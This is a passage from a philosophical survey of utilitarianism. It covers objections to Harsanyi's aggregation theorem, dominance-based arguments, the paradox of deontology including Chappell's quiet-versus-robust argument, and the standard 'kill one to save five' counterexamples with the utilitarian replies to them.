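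Other egalitarians object to the rule about unanimity. The first step of Harsanyi's proof treats a toss between "both do well" and "neither does" as no better than a toss between "only Ben does well" and "only Cora does". Each person's chances are the same in both tosses, but the first always ends in equality and the second never does. The economist Roger Myerson published a version of this case in 1981. Someone who cares about equality in the final outcome will prefer the first toss and so reject this step. Diamond's example will not persuade her, though, because even a fair lottery for the kidney leaves one person with nothing. The two objections conflict, and no single small repair to the theorem satisfies both groups.

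Unanimity is also a poor guide when it rests on conflicting beliefs. Two duellists may both prefer to fight because each is 90 per cent sure of winning. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued that people are the final authority on their own tastes but not on matters of fact. This does not refute the theorem, which assumes agreed probabilities, but it makes the theorem harder to apply to real policies.

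Another objection is to expected utility theory itself. In an example from the French economist Maurice Allais, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. Offered an 11 per cent chance of $1 million or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million. Within each pair, both options share an 89 per cent chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. The pairs are otherwise identical, so this pattern of choices violates the independence axiom. Defenders of the theory think these people are making a mistake, and critics think the theory is too strict even for individuals. Either way, the utilitarian argument would be stronger if it did not need the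 axiom.

### Arguments from dominance

*Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) replaces the premise of expected utility theory with two weaker principles. Under the first, one prospect is better for society than another if its outcome is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some state. Under the second, a prospect is better if everyone's chances are at least as good and someone's are better, in a sense that even very cautious people accept. For example, if heads and tails are equally likely, a prospect that gives Ben 9 on heads and 1 on tails is better for him than one that gives him 1 on heads and 7 on tails, because both give him a half chance of 1, but the first gives him a half chance of 9 instead of 7.

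Together with some technical assumptions, these principles imply that society should transform each person's well-being in some way, such as by taking its square root, and maximise the expected sum of the results. To illustrate the idea of the proof with numbers that have already been transformed, suppose a coin toss gives Ben 3 and Cora 2 on heads, and Ben 1 and Cora 4 on tails.

| Step | Heads: Ben, Cora | Tails: Ben, Cora | Why it is equally good |
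|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2 | 1, 4 | |
| 1 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | Each state has the same total as before |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | Ben's and Cora's chances are unchanged |
| 3 | 10, 0 | 0, 0 | Each state has the same total as before |

Any prospect can be reduced in this way to its grand total, so the total must be what matters. The table assumes that adding is right within a single state, where there is no risk, and the paper has to prove that separately. The main step is to show that how well off Ana is cannot affect which of two arrangements for Ben and Cora is better. If it could, one could construct two prospects that gave everybody the same chances, even though one was at least as good as the other in every state and better in some.

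Harsanyi's third argument, developed from a 1952 proof by Marcus Fleming, assumed this independence from unaffected people. Egalitarians reject it, since whether a gain to Ben makes society less equal depends on how everyone else is doing. Gustafsson and his co-authors instead derive it from weaker principles, so egalitarians must say which of those is wrong. Most would reject the one about individuals, because step 2 of the table replaces a toss in which Ben and Cora do well on different outcomes with one in which they do well on the same outcome, and Myerson's egalitarian denies that these are equally good.

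The paper has an answer for her in cases where the number of people is not fixed. The principle for individuals then applies only to people who are certain to exist, and only when the same reshuffling of states works for all of them, so it no longer conflicts with Myerson's example. Surprisingly, it still counts against averaging, the rule that Harsanyi's veil seemed to favour. Suppose Ana will exist only if a coin lands heads, and will then have 1 whatever we do. Ben will certainly exist, and we can give him either 1 on heads and 7 on tails, or 9 on heads and 1 on tails. The second option is better for Ben and makes no difference to Ana. But a utilitarian who averages well-being expects an average of 4 from the first and only 3 from the second, so she chooses the first, which makes Ben worse off and benefits nobody. The egalitarian still has a problem, however, because the axioms taken together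 imply that Myerson's two tosses are equally good, even though no single axiom does.

Prioritarians can accept all of it. If the transformation is a square root, the formula gives priority to the worse off. Ben's and Cora's wishes in the original coin example don't rule this out, because neither an even chance of 16 or 0 nor a certain 7 is better than the other on the paper's undemanding test. Cibinel (2024) gets closer to Harsanyi by combining dominance for society with the full ex ante Pareto principle, which does respect people's own attitudes to risk. Together with a few weak assumptions, these principles require ranking policies by a sum of individual utilities. That sum measures total well-being only if utility and well-being are the same thing, so Sen's objection still applies.

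In *Classical Utilitarianism Revisited*, Alexandrie (2025) sets the unit of well-being without relying on gambles. If a person's lifetime well-being is the sum of how well off she is at each moment, then very weak principles of dominance and equal treatment yield the classical formula, with no priority for the worse off. Alexandrie holds that this result escapes the main ethical objections to earlier ones. But it relies more heavily on the assumption about lifetimes, which brings back the problem of the long-lived oyster. People who think a life is more than the sum of its moments will reject that assumption.

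## The argument that moral constraints are paradoxical

Harsanyi's theorem, if it works, only ranks outcomes, so it doesn't rule out moral constraints. Utilitarians need a separate argument against constraints, and the best-known one starts from the deontologist's own conviction that killing is terribly wrong.

### The old puzzle

Robert Nozick raised the problem against his own view in 1974, and Walen restates it in *Doing, Allowing, and Disabling*. If killing innocent people is horrible enough to forbid, it seems that we should aim to minimize it. Yet a constraint forbids killing one person even when doing so would prevent five other killings. Samuel Scheffler pressed the point in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), and philosophers now call it the paradox of deontology. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, applies it to injuries and lies as well as killings.

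In a case from Nair's *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*, if Mary does not murder a certain innocent person, Sally and Tim will each murder somebody else. If she does, neither will. Most people think Mary must not commit the murder. They also think she should not break a promise to get two other people to keep theirs.

This problem is harder for deontologists than the usual complaint that they let rights stand in the way of the general welfare. It is easy to see why a right not to be killed might outweigh other people's comfort, but Sally's and Tim's victims have the same right as Mary's victim, and there are two of them. Consequentialists who care about rights cannot solve the problem either. If it seems wrong for a judge to convict an innocent man to stop a riot, they can count the injustice as a bad part of the outcome and conclude that he should not convict. But counting murders as bad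 in themselves does not explain why Mary should not kill, because more murders happen if she refrains.

Constraints also go beyond the familiar idea that morality leaves people some freedom. Most people think a violinist may spend her savings on a better instrument even though a charity would do more good with the money, but she is also free to give the money to the charity. A constraint forbids Mary from doing what would be best.

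Nozick answered that a constraint limits what each person may do in pursuit of her goals and is not itself one of those goals. "Do not murder" forbids Mary to murder, but it does not require her to minimize the number of murders in the world. Philosophers call such a rule agent-relative, because it gives each person the task of not committing murder herself. Family duties are agent-relative too. A father ought to feed his own children, and few people think he should neglect them to get two other fathers to feed theirs.

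That answer removes the apparent contradiction, since the puzzle arises only for someone who must minimise whatever she thinks terrible. But it needs careful wording. Suppose Mary has poisoned five people and can save them only by killing a sixth. If her task is to commit as few murders as possible, she should kill the sixth, which few deontologists accept. In *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, Johnson therefore proposes that constraints are relative to a time as well as to a person. On this view, Mary must not murder now, even if she will have committed more murders over her lifetime as a result.

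### Looking for a foundation

Agent-relativity describes the structure of a constraint but does not explain why morality should include constraints with that structure. Scheffler worried that deontologists had only "intuitions in search of a foundation", and several philosophers have tried to supply one.

Frances Kamm grounds constraints in the victim's high moral status, which she calls inviolability. She holds that this status consists in what others may do to a person. If Mary may kill one person to prevent two murders, then others may kill anyone for that purpose, including the two people she saves. If she may not, everyone has the higher status, even the people whom Sally and Tim murder, because nobody was permitted to kill them. A murder wrongs its victim without lowering his status, so Mary cannot protect anyone's inviolability by committing one.

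This explains well why the number of violations is not what matters. Shelly Kagan objected that people might also have a second status, saveability, which would require others to do whatever it takes to save them. A constraint makes everyone less saveable, so Kamm needs a reason to think inviolability matters more. We also cannot infer that we have a high status just because it would be good to have. Bruns (2021) separates a puzzle about the rationality of constraints from a puzzle about value and answers both with a stronger form of inviolability, "hyperinviolability".

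Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, grounds the constraint in the relation between an agent and the people she would wrong. Henning (2025) defends the ban on killing one person to save another by appeal to inertia, the idea that changing the course of events is harder to justify than leaving it alone. Earlier writers had made this appeal without convincingly explaining why morality should have any inertia, which Henning tries to do. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, gives each agent her own ranking of outcomes, based on a Kantian theory of value, so that Mary can rank the outcome in which she murders nobody above the one with fewer murders. Nair calls theories of this kind close cousins of consequentialism, because they still require people to bring about the best outcome but have no single ranking for everyone.

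All these accounts concern what Mary should do. Richard Chappell asks what the rest of us should hope she does.

### Quiet and robust deontology

Chappell sketched his argument in a blog post, *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020). In a talk announced in NTU's *Preference and Prevention* (2022), he concluded that we must reject constraints altogether. The finished paper, "Preference and Prevention: A New Paradox of Deontology", which the journal *Free & Equal* announced in June 2025, gives deontologists a way to avoid that conclusion, though it has a drawback.

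The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of deontologist. Robust deontologists think that bystanders too should generally want people to respect constraints. Quiet deontologists think that a constraint gives a reason only to the person who might break it, and everyone else should hope for the better outcome. Both make exceptions for a bystander with a strong personal stake, such as a parent whose child is one of the five.

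Chappell illustrates the difference between quiet and robust deontologists in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021). A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a man on a footbridge could stop it by pushing a bystander into its path. Ard, a quiet deontologist, wants the five to live so much that he cannot help shouting "Push!" The man tells Ard to do it himself, but Ard says he mustn't, because it would be wrong. When the man points out that it would be just as wrong for him, Ard replies that this is not his concern. Anders, a robust deontologist, shouts at the man to stop and tackles him. Chappell, who would have the bystander pushed, thinks both deontologists are misguided but finds Anders far more principled.

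Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, argued in 2018 that Anders is right according to ordinary morality. He held that, generally, if you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should not want anybody else to do it either. Chappell found this convincing in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), which discussed Setiya's paper before it was published. Tom Dougherty had already shown in 2013 that a constraint can be expressed as a shared aim that no one kills to prevent more killings by others. But the original puzzle then returns. Suppose five people are about to kill for this reason, and a sixth could stop them all by one more killing of the same kind. The robust deontologist must say that the sixth killing would be worse than the other five together, and must say the same of a further killing that would prevent several like the sixth.

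Chappell's summary of the 2025 paper, *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, gives two of his reasons for thinking that deontologists ought to prefer the robust view. First, it protects them from the charge that they care mainly about keeping their own hands clean. If they refuse to push out of respect for the dignity of the man on the bridge, it would be odd for that dignity to require nothing of the people watching. Second, the robust view avoids making right action regrettable, whereas Ard has to be sorry whenever someone who knows all the facts does exactly what morality requires.

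### Four outcomes

In Chappell's new argument, five murderers are each about to kill a different victim, and a man called Protagonist may be able to stop them by killing a sixth person.

| Outcome | What Protagonist does | The other five murders | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | Happen | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills the sixth person to save the five | Do not happen | 1 |
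| Failed Prevention | Kills the sixth person to save the five | Happen anyway | 6 |
| Six Killings | Kills the sixth person for fun | Happen | 6 |

Chappell calls one outcome *vastly* preferable to another if we should prefer it to the other more strongly than we should prefer that one ordinary murder not happen. His proof has seven steps.

1. Protagonist acts wrongly in One Killing to Prevent Five, because he breaks a constraint, and he ought to bring about Five Killings instead. Chappell assumes this in order to refute it.
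2. When an act is wrong because it breaks an important constraint, a neutral observer may prefer the outcome of the permissible alternative.
3. So a neutral observer may prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
4. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly preferable to Failed Prevention.
5. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings.
6. So a neutral observer may vastly prefer Five Killings to Six Killings.
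7. But no neutral observer may, because the two differ by exactly one ordinary murder.

Steps 6 and 7 contradict each other. Step 6 follows because no two places in a ranking are farther apart than the top and the bottom.

Suppose an ordinary murder has a value of −1, so that Five Killings has −5 and Six Killings has −6. Anyone who prefers Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five must give the second a value below −5, say −5.5. By step 5, Failed Prevention has a value of at least −6, so rescuing the five is better than failing to rescue them by at most 0.5. That is half the disvalue of one murder, although five people's lives depend on it. Any other value below −5 also makes rescuing the five matter less than preventing one murder.

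The earlier version, *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), held that a deontologist *must* prefer Five Killings, but the 2025 proof works even if she says only that bystanders are *allowed* to prefer it. She therefore can't answer the proof just by saying that a decent person may have no preference between two such terrible outcomes. She must also say that it would be wrong for anyone neutral to prefer Five Killings.

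### Ways out for the robust deontologist

Step 4 is hard to reject. Once Protagonist has killed the sixth person, nothing can bring that person back, and what remains open is whether five more people die. A reader of *The Cost of Constraints* doubted this step because Protagonist acts equally wrongly whether or not his plan works. That is true, but step 4 concerns what to hope for, and a bystander can think the killing equally wrong either way and still hope that it saves the five.

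Setiya noticed that his view requires us to prefer even two random murders to One Killing to Prevent Five, and he defended this result. He argued that if people will die unless somebody rescues them by a wrongful killing, their situation is already as bad as if they were simply going to die. Ethically speaking, "the damage has been done". One Killing to Prevent Five therefore starts out as bad as Five Killings and gets worse when a sixth person dies. Chappell replies that if the damage was done when the five came under threat, little is gained by saving them, and that Setiya's view therefore shows too little concern for them.

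Setiya might answer that the damage counts as done only while a wrongful killing is the sole means of rescue. After the killing, no further wrong is needed, and the bystander can hope wholeheartedly that the five survive. Her preferences would then change when the sixth person dies. This reply is more promising, but it has a strange result. Suppose the bystander knows that Protagonist is certain to kill by pressing a button, and she notices beforehand that a loose wire may stop the button from saving the five. By her ranking at that moment, mending the wire is worth less trouble than preventing one murder. A minute later she will wish that she had gone to five times the trouble, although she will have learned nothing unexpected.

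Another response is to reject step 5 and rank Failed Prevention far below Six Killings. If its value is −10.5, the five lives are worth 5 again. But then a man who kills someone in a failed attempt to save five people has done something five and a half times as bad as a man who kills for fun, even though both treat their victim as something to use and the first had a much better motive.

A reader of *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* proposed a case that illustrates the same problem. Six killers are each about to murder someone for fun. If the sixth succeeds, he will also cause the other five to fail, though he doesn't care about that. Chappell agreed that an impartial bystander should hope that only the sixth succeeds, and admitted that he was not sure how to reconcile this with what deontologists should say about other cases. The robust deontologist seems to have to hope that the sixth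 murder succeeds if the murderer is killing for fun, but that it fails if he is killing to save five lives.

### Ways out for the quiet deontologist

The quiet deontologist rejects step 2. She agrees that Protagonist must not kill but denies that this gives anyone else a reason to want him not to. She can accept every later premise and rank the outcomes just as a utilitarian does.

Most deontologists may already agree with her. In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, Chappell says that almost every deontologist who commented on his paper, including every critical referee, ended up accepting the quiet view. He names Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon as exceptions. One leading journal rejected the paper as uninteresting on the grounds that nobody now held the robust view. These are responses to one philosopher's paper, not a survey, but if they are typical, the proof refutes a minority position, and the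 dispute depends on how bad the quiet view is.

Chappell thinks it is very bad that the quiet deontologist has to admit that a neutral person should not want others to follow her theory, even if they follow it perfectly. This is stranger than what utilitarians may have to admit, which is that the world would go worse if people believed their theory, because people would apply it badly. Chappell compares the quiet deontologist to an egoist who urges everyone else to be selfish.

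But people have duties that outsiders may reasonably regret. A reader gave the example of a hired bodyguard who must protect his client from a small injury when he could instead save a stranger from a much larger one. Chappell answers that the bodyguard took on a special obligation, whereas a constraint binds everyone. That difference is real, but the example still shows that a duty can be genuine even if bystanders aren't glad that people keep it.

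How easy the quiet view is to accept depends partly on what explains the constraint. If Protagonist owes something to his would-be victim because of their relation to each other, as Steuwer's account suggests, it is not surprising that third parties have different reasons. The view seems harder to combine with an explanation based on inviolability, because a person's status seems to be everyone's concern. Kamm could reply that, on her account, everyone has the same status in One Killing to Prevent Five as in Five Killings, since what people may permissibly do is the same in both. A bystander who cares about inviolability could then be glad that the five are alive without thinking it was permissible to save them by killing someone.

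Chappell draws large practical conclusions from the quiet view. In his voting version of the footbridge case, a robot will push the man if most of the votes cast are for it, and the onlookers who can vote are one utilitarian and several quiet deontologists. Voting for the push might make the deontologists complicit, but they have no reason to vote against it, since they want the five to live. So they should abstain and let the utilitarian win. Chappell thinks the same reasoning means they should stop campaigning against kidney markets and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

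The inference from the bridge to public policy is too quick. One reader pointed out that there may also be a constraint against *letting* someone die as a means to saving others. Most people would object to a doctor who left a curable patient to die for his organs. A quiet deontologist who accepts this constraint has a reason of her own to vote against the robot, or to stop the man on the bridge. Chappell replied that she would still have to wish she had been too far away to help, which is uncomfortable but much less damaging than having to do nothing. Many opponents of kidney markets also believe that such markets would harm the poor, an objection to the outcome that does not depend on any constraint.

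A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that breaking a constraint rarely produces a better outcome, as utilitarians themselves often insist, so a quiet deontologist can expect the world to go better if most people believe in constraints. She can then argue for her view in public both because it is true and because belief in it does good. Chappell thought this broadly right, and utilitarians use the same kind of reasoning to recommend firm rules. He added that she should be careful about where she applies it, doubted that it covers most public policy, and suggested that she ought to be much friendlier to two-level utilitarianism than deontologists usually are. The last point seems fair. The charge that her public arguments make no sense is then reduced to a request that she check their effects.

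### Whether talk of preference assumes consequentialism

Some deontologists will object that the argument is unfair from the start. They do not decide what is right by ranking outcomes, so they see no reason to say which of Chappell's four outcomes they prefer. One reader objected that our obligations concern choices, and that we have at most an indirect duty to shape our preferences.

Setiya's work gives the protest some support. Chappell reports in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) that Setiya defines consequentialism by two claims: you should do whatever has the consequences you should prefer, and what you should prefer does not depend on who you are. A robust deontologist can accept both and still refuse to kill, because she thinks everybody should prefer Five Killings. By that definition Setiya's refusal to kill is consequentialist, so he concluded, surprisingly,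 that consequentialists need not kill one person to prevent more killings. Chappell rejects the definition as both too strong and too weak.

In the more usual sense, a consequentialist thinks that an act is wrong *because* its outcome is worse. Step 2 instead starts with an act that is wrong for whatever reason the deontologist gives, and allows an observer to care about that. It is not a claim that the observer's preference makes the act wrong. If the deontologist answers that the wrongness of an act has no bearing on what other people may want, she holds the quiet view, and the argument does not apply to her.

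The objection is stronger against the idea that all four outcomes belong on one scale. Philippa Foot argued in 1985 that talk of better and worse states of affairs belongs within morality, as the aim of benevolence, and gives us no standpoint for judging the rest of morality. Someone who agrees may refuse to compare Five Killings with One Killing to Prevent Five. But she can hardly refuse to compare One Killing to Prevent Five with Failed Prevention, since a benevolent person would mind whether five more people died. If she then ranks all the outcomes by benevolence, she prefers the single killing and becomes a quiet deontologist. To keep the robust view, she must say that respect for constraints should shape what bystanders want but has no place in a ranking. This position is possible and would block step 3, but she then has to explain what it means for Anders to want the man not to push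 when Anders cannot say that he prefers what will happen if the man refrains.

### What would follow

If the argument is sound, constraints either do not exist or are private to the person who might break them. Neither result shows that only well-being matters. Chappell acknowledges in a footnote that his argument leaves open how to value outcomes. A person could care about equality or knowledge, or hold that we should minimize violations of rights, whoever commits them. Someone who held that last view would kill one person to prevent five murders but might refuse to kill one to save five from drowning, whereas a utilitarian would kill the one if nothing else were at stake. Chappell knows of nobody who seriously defends this view about minimizing violations.

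The proof also leaves intact the freedom illustrated by the violinist case, because it attacks only the claim that doing the best is sometimes forbidden. A quiet deontologist can still refuse to do everything that a robust one refuses to do. She can agree with a critic of utilitarianism that a surgeon acts wrongly if he kills a healthy patient for the patient's organs. But unless she thinks the killing would make things worse in some other way, she cannot add, as most readers of such cases would like to, that an onlooker with no stake in the matter should hope the surgeon does not do it.

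## Killing one to save five: the standard counterexamples

Critics of utilitarianism usually describe an act that would do the most good and ask whether it is right, rather than what an onlooker should hope for. They expect everyone to say no. In the best-known cases, a surgeon kills a healthy patient for his organs, a judge has an innocent man hanged to calm a mob, and a woman kills her grandmother and gives her grandmother's money to charity.

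### Where the cases come from

The hanging case is the oldest of the three. In 1947 the Oxford philosopher E. F. Carritt imagined that a very cruel crime had become common and nobody could catch the criminals. Hanging an innocent man might deter them as effectively as hanging a guilty one if everyone believed the charge, and Carritt thought a utilitarian would have to approve. McCloskey (1965) argued in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment* that rule utilitarianism also dictates unjust punishments.

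*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) gave the case its usual form. Rioters hold five hostages and will kill them unless a judge produces the culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who did it, but he can frame someone and have him executed. Foot compared the judge with the driver of a runaway tram who can avoid five workmen only by steering onto a track where one man is working. Most people would tell the driver to steer but are appalled at the idea of framing an innocent person, although one person dies instead of five in both cases.

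Foot also asked why doctors may withhold a scarce drug from one patient in order to save five, but may not kill a man to make a serum from his body. Thomson gave the best-known version of this problem in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). A surgeon has five patients who will die today without transplants. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up, and the surgeon asks him for his organs. He refuses. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate without his consent.

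The grandmother case comes from Dan Moller's book *Governing Least*, and the economist Bryan Caplan reproduced the passage on Econlib in 2019. Grandma keeps tens of thousands of dollars under her mattress, and only you know about it. One small push would probably kill her. You could then give the money away and save many lives, whereas her heirs would spend it on fancy cars and vacations.

A common version of the grandmother example puts the sum at $10,000. The charity evaluator GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* page, updated in September 2025, estimates that malaria nets save one life for every $5,500 and vitamin A supplements one for every $3,500. So $10,000 would save about 1.8 lives through nets or 2.9 through supplements. GiveWell (2021) explains that the figures are averages for grants made from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500, and that such estimates are often highly uncertain.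 The uncertainty does little to weaken the objection, because malaria kills mostly children under five. If Grandma has five years left and each child gains sixty, the nets would add about 109 years of life, while killing her would take away five. Ted Gioia's sale of a grandmother looked good only because he left out her suffering, but this calculation includes what the victim loses and still favours killing her.

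### The argument

All three cases support an argument of the same form. For the surgeon it runs:

1. If utilitarianism is true, the surgeon ought to kill the young man.
2. The surgeon ought not to kill the young man.
3. So utilitarianism is false.

The argument is valid, so nobody can consistently accept both premises and reject the conclusion. A utilitarian can deny the first premise by showing that the killing would not do the most good. She can weaken the second by explaining why the killing would seem wrong even if it were right, or she can reject it and accept that the killing is right. She can also reply that rival theories have implications just as bad. That reply challenges neither premise, so it cannot defeat the argument by itself, but it may show that no theory can respect every judgement people make about such cases.

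### Whether the killing would do the most good

If the public found out that a surgeon had killed a patient to save five others, many people would stay away from hospitals and die of illnesses that doctors could have treated. Suppose 1,000 people would die this way. The operation saves a net four lives, so on average it does more harm than good if the chance of discovery is above 0.4 per cent. Few surgeons could be 99.6 per cent sure that the nurses, the pathologists and the patient's family would all notice nothing.

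The surgeon may also have overlooked a better option. *Counterintuitive intuitions*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, points out that if the patient who needs a heart dies a little before the others, his lungs and kidneys can save the other four. The surgeon can then save as many people as he would by killing the young man, without violating anyone's rights and with one fewer transplant to perform. The critic can rule this out with a further assumption, but the post argues that a story built on so many strange assumptions is a poor guide to anything.

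The same kind of reply works fairly well for the judge. Kai Nielsen argued in 1972 that word would eventually get out, people would stop trusting verdicts, and mobs would learn to get what they want by making threats. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) defended utilitarians against Carritt by asking who has the authority to decide that an innocent man should hang. If certain officials have it, the question is whether the institution that gives them this power, which he named "telishment", would benefit society. Nobody could check these officials, and citizens would not know whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be next. Rawls concluded that a utilitarian could hardly justify it. Binder and Smith (2000), in *Framed*, add that Bentham was mainly concerned with designing governments that could identify the public good and be seen to pursue it, which rules out deceiving the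 public.

These are good arguments against giving officials a power to frame people, but they are less help in the case of a judge who has no such power and lies once. The same problem can also arise in the legislature, as Byas argues in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob* against those who want lawmakers to aim at good results and judges to punish only the guilty. Suppose vigilantes will brutally attack blasphemers unless the legislature makes blasphemy an offence, punishable mostly by fines. Lawmakers who aim at good results must then punish people who have done nothing wrong.

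A utilitarian who opposes the killing because of its bad side effects concedes that the young man's refusal does not settle the matter, and that killing him would be right if the surgeon could be sure of never being caught. She also needs evidence that such killings would keep people away from hospitals, since doctors' mistakes regularly kill patients and people still go. The side-effects reply is weakest for Grandma, whose death would look like an accident and would not damage any court or hospital. The killer should still distrust her own reasoning, since her plan harms someone who has not agreed to it and depends on secrecy, but the critic can remove this doubt about the killer's judgement by making the story more definite.

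### What people are reacting to

In *Utilitarianism and Reflective Equilibrium* (2022), Richard Chappell argues that anyone who killed a patient because of such a calculation would be morally reckless, since acts of this type usually end in disaster. A utilitarian can condemn the surgeon's recklessness even in the rare case that turns out well. People horrified by the surgeon may be responding to that recklessness and reporting their response as a judgement that the act itself would be wrong.

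How the story is told may also distort the reaction. Thomson describes the young man's check-up and gives him a polite line of dialogue, but describes the five mainly by the organs they need. People may also favour whatever happens if nobody acts. If none of the six knew who had the healthy organs, each would have five chances in six of surviving if the surgeon operated and one in six if he did not, so all six would want him to operate. A critic will answer that the young man knows he is the healthy one and has refused.

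Explaining where a judgement comes from does not show that it is false. A rule against killing patients is useful, and that may be why we feel so strongly about it, but the rule might also be true. At most, this reply shows that our horror is weak evidence that the killing is wrong, because we would feel it whether or not the killing was right.

The explanation also has to fit the case of the runaway tram. Thomson changed Foot's version so that the driver has fainted and a passer-by can throw a switch, killing one workman to save five. The passer-by acts in a hurry on doubtful information, yet Thomson thinks he may do it, and most people agree. So people must object to more than recklessness in the surgeon's case. A utilitarian may say that the surgeon's act threatens trust in hospitals and the passer-by's does not, but this difference disappears if nobody will ever find out what the surgeon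 did.

### When secrecy and success are certain

Critics therefore remove the risk by supposing that the surgeon knows all five patients will recover and no one will ever find out about the killing. If people objected because of the risk, they should now object less, but many object just as strongly.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that people think killing your grandmother for charity is wrong because killing people is very wrong, and killing a member of your own family especially so, not because it might have bad effects on society. The essay appears to be a utilitarian's April Fools' imitation of the critics, since it includes jokes about people who care about soil worms and shrimp, but serious critics use the same argument. On this view, a utilitarian who brings up hospital scandals is picking out incidental features of the case to make the calculation give the right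 answer. Foot had already tested a similar case by replacing the judge with a private individual who kills an innocent man and passes him off as the criminal. No court is corrupted, but she still found the idea horrifying.

How much this proves depends on whether our reactions can take account of a guarantee that nobody has in real life. *All My Writings On Utilitarianism*, a collection by the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog, asks whether you should abuse your spouse if that were the right thing to do. The answer is yes by definition, but people still want to say no, so their reactions do not always follow what they have been asked to suppose.

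The comparison is imperfect. We may refuse to suppose that abuse is *right* because we cannot see how it could be. In the surgeon's story we have to suppose only certain facts, and people do that easily in other cases. When told that the workman on the side track cannot get out of the way, they accept it and judge the case. If they accept the facts about the tram but cannot accept the facts about the surgeon, the utilitarian has to explain why. She might reply that a lifetime of hearing that murder is terrible explains the difference, which experiments could partly test. Until she can support that claim, people's unchanged reaction to the surgeon's case is evidence against her.

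### Accepting the verdict

Chappell would accept killing the young man if the surgeon had completely reliable testimony that it would save the most lives and have no unintended effects. He calls this a bitter pill, but says that after vividly imagining the lives of the five, he has no trouble endorsing the act. Bentham's Bulldog says "of course" the surgeon should kill the young man.

A utilitarian can add that a theory can correct common opinion only if it sometimes disagrees with it, and that Bentham's views on animals and women once seemed absurd. Bentham, however, was asking people to stop harming those whose interests they had overlooked, while accepting the surgeon's act would remove a protection that nearly everyone now believes in. The utilitarian will reply that in this case people are overlooking the interests of the five patients.

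Moller doubts that utilitarians really believe in sacrificing one person to help others. He says they often urge people to give up their own money but hardly ever urge them to sacrifice somebody else. He also gives a milder example than the grandmother case, in which your son is a doctor who is careless with his finances, and you could move $1,000 of his money to a charity without anyone noticing. Moller argues that utilitarians do not teach their children to steal from friends for famine relief, even when nobody would find out, and do not even regard such theft as an ideal that they fail to reach.

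Readers of Caplan's post gave two answers. One was that everybody accepts some sacrifice of others, since we keep courts for their wider benefits even though they foreseeably convict some innocent people. This is true, but courts try to avoid such convictions, whereas Foot's judge needs his victim to hang. The other was that a utilitarian who publicly recommended secret theft would lose people's trust and do less good. That explains why she keeps quiet but not why she feels no temptation to take her son's money. The two-level utilitarian has a better explanation, which is that a parent has reason to want firm habits of honesty, and with those habits she will not feel tempted.

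Utilitarians who accept that the one should be killed concede that their theory does not fit our considered judgements about these cases. They have to show that other considerations outweigh this, such as the strength of the arguments for utilitarianism or the weakness of the alternatives.

### How many lives would justify killing one?

Deontologists have trouble saying what makes the surgeon's case different from the tram driver's. Foot argues that our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few as possible, while the judge would be injuring one person in order to help others. But if Thomson's passer-by left the switch alone, he would only be letting the five die, so on Foot's account he seems required to do so.

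Thomson also doubts that the surgeon is wrong because he uses the young man as a means. The surgeon needs the young man's body, while the passer-by would be glad to find the side track empty. But if the side track looped back towards the five, and only the body of the workman on it would stop the trolley, the passer-by would need him there too. Thomson cannot believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. Her objections leave no agreed explanation of why the surgeon is wrong, though the judgement that he is wrong can still be correct.

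The utilitarian can then ask how many lives would be enough to justify the killing. Suppose that killing the young man would let scientists grow organs for a million patients. An absolutist says the surgeon must still refuse, even for a billion. Most people find this harder to accept than the utilitarian's view of the original case. Nielsen made the same point by asking whether the judge should let the universe be destroyed rather than punish one innocent man.

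Moderate deontologists hold that a constraint gives way when enough is at stake. They forbid killing one person to save five but allow killing one to save a million, so there must be a threshold in between. Critics call any particular threshold arbitrary. If 1,000 lives are enough, it is hard to see why 999 are not. A moderate can answer that the boundary is vague, like the number of grains that make a heap, or that there is an exact figure but nobody knows it. Either way, rights and lives still have to be weighed against each other somehow. Utilitarians who recognise several goods in a life, such as knowledge and friendship, have the same problem when they weigh one good against another. Caplan also thinks the arbitrariness should not worry anyone who relies on intuitions. He says our intuitions are clear when killing one would save fewer than five, and that this settles almost every real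 case, given how uncertain the world is.

### When the killing is only a risk

Uncertainty is also a problem for thresholds, because an act may only *risk* killing someone. Suppose a moderate deontologist sets the threshold at 1,000 lives. She would not let an ambulance driver run over a man lying in the road, even if that were the only way to get a patient to hospital in time. But every fast drive carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. Imagine a city whose ambulances make 500 urgent runs a year, each of which saves one patient and has a 1 in 500 chance of killing a pedestrian. In real cities the risk is far lower.

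She might say that the ban ignores small risks, so each run is permissible. But together the 500 runs have a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one person, and they save only 500 people, half the number she requires. She would then have to forbid the whole year's service if the mayor approved it with a single signature, even though she would permit each run separately.

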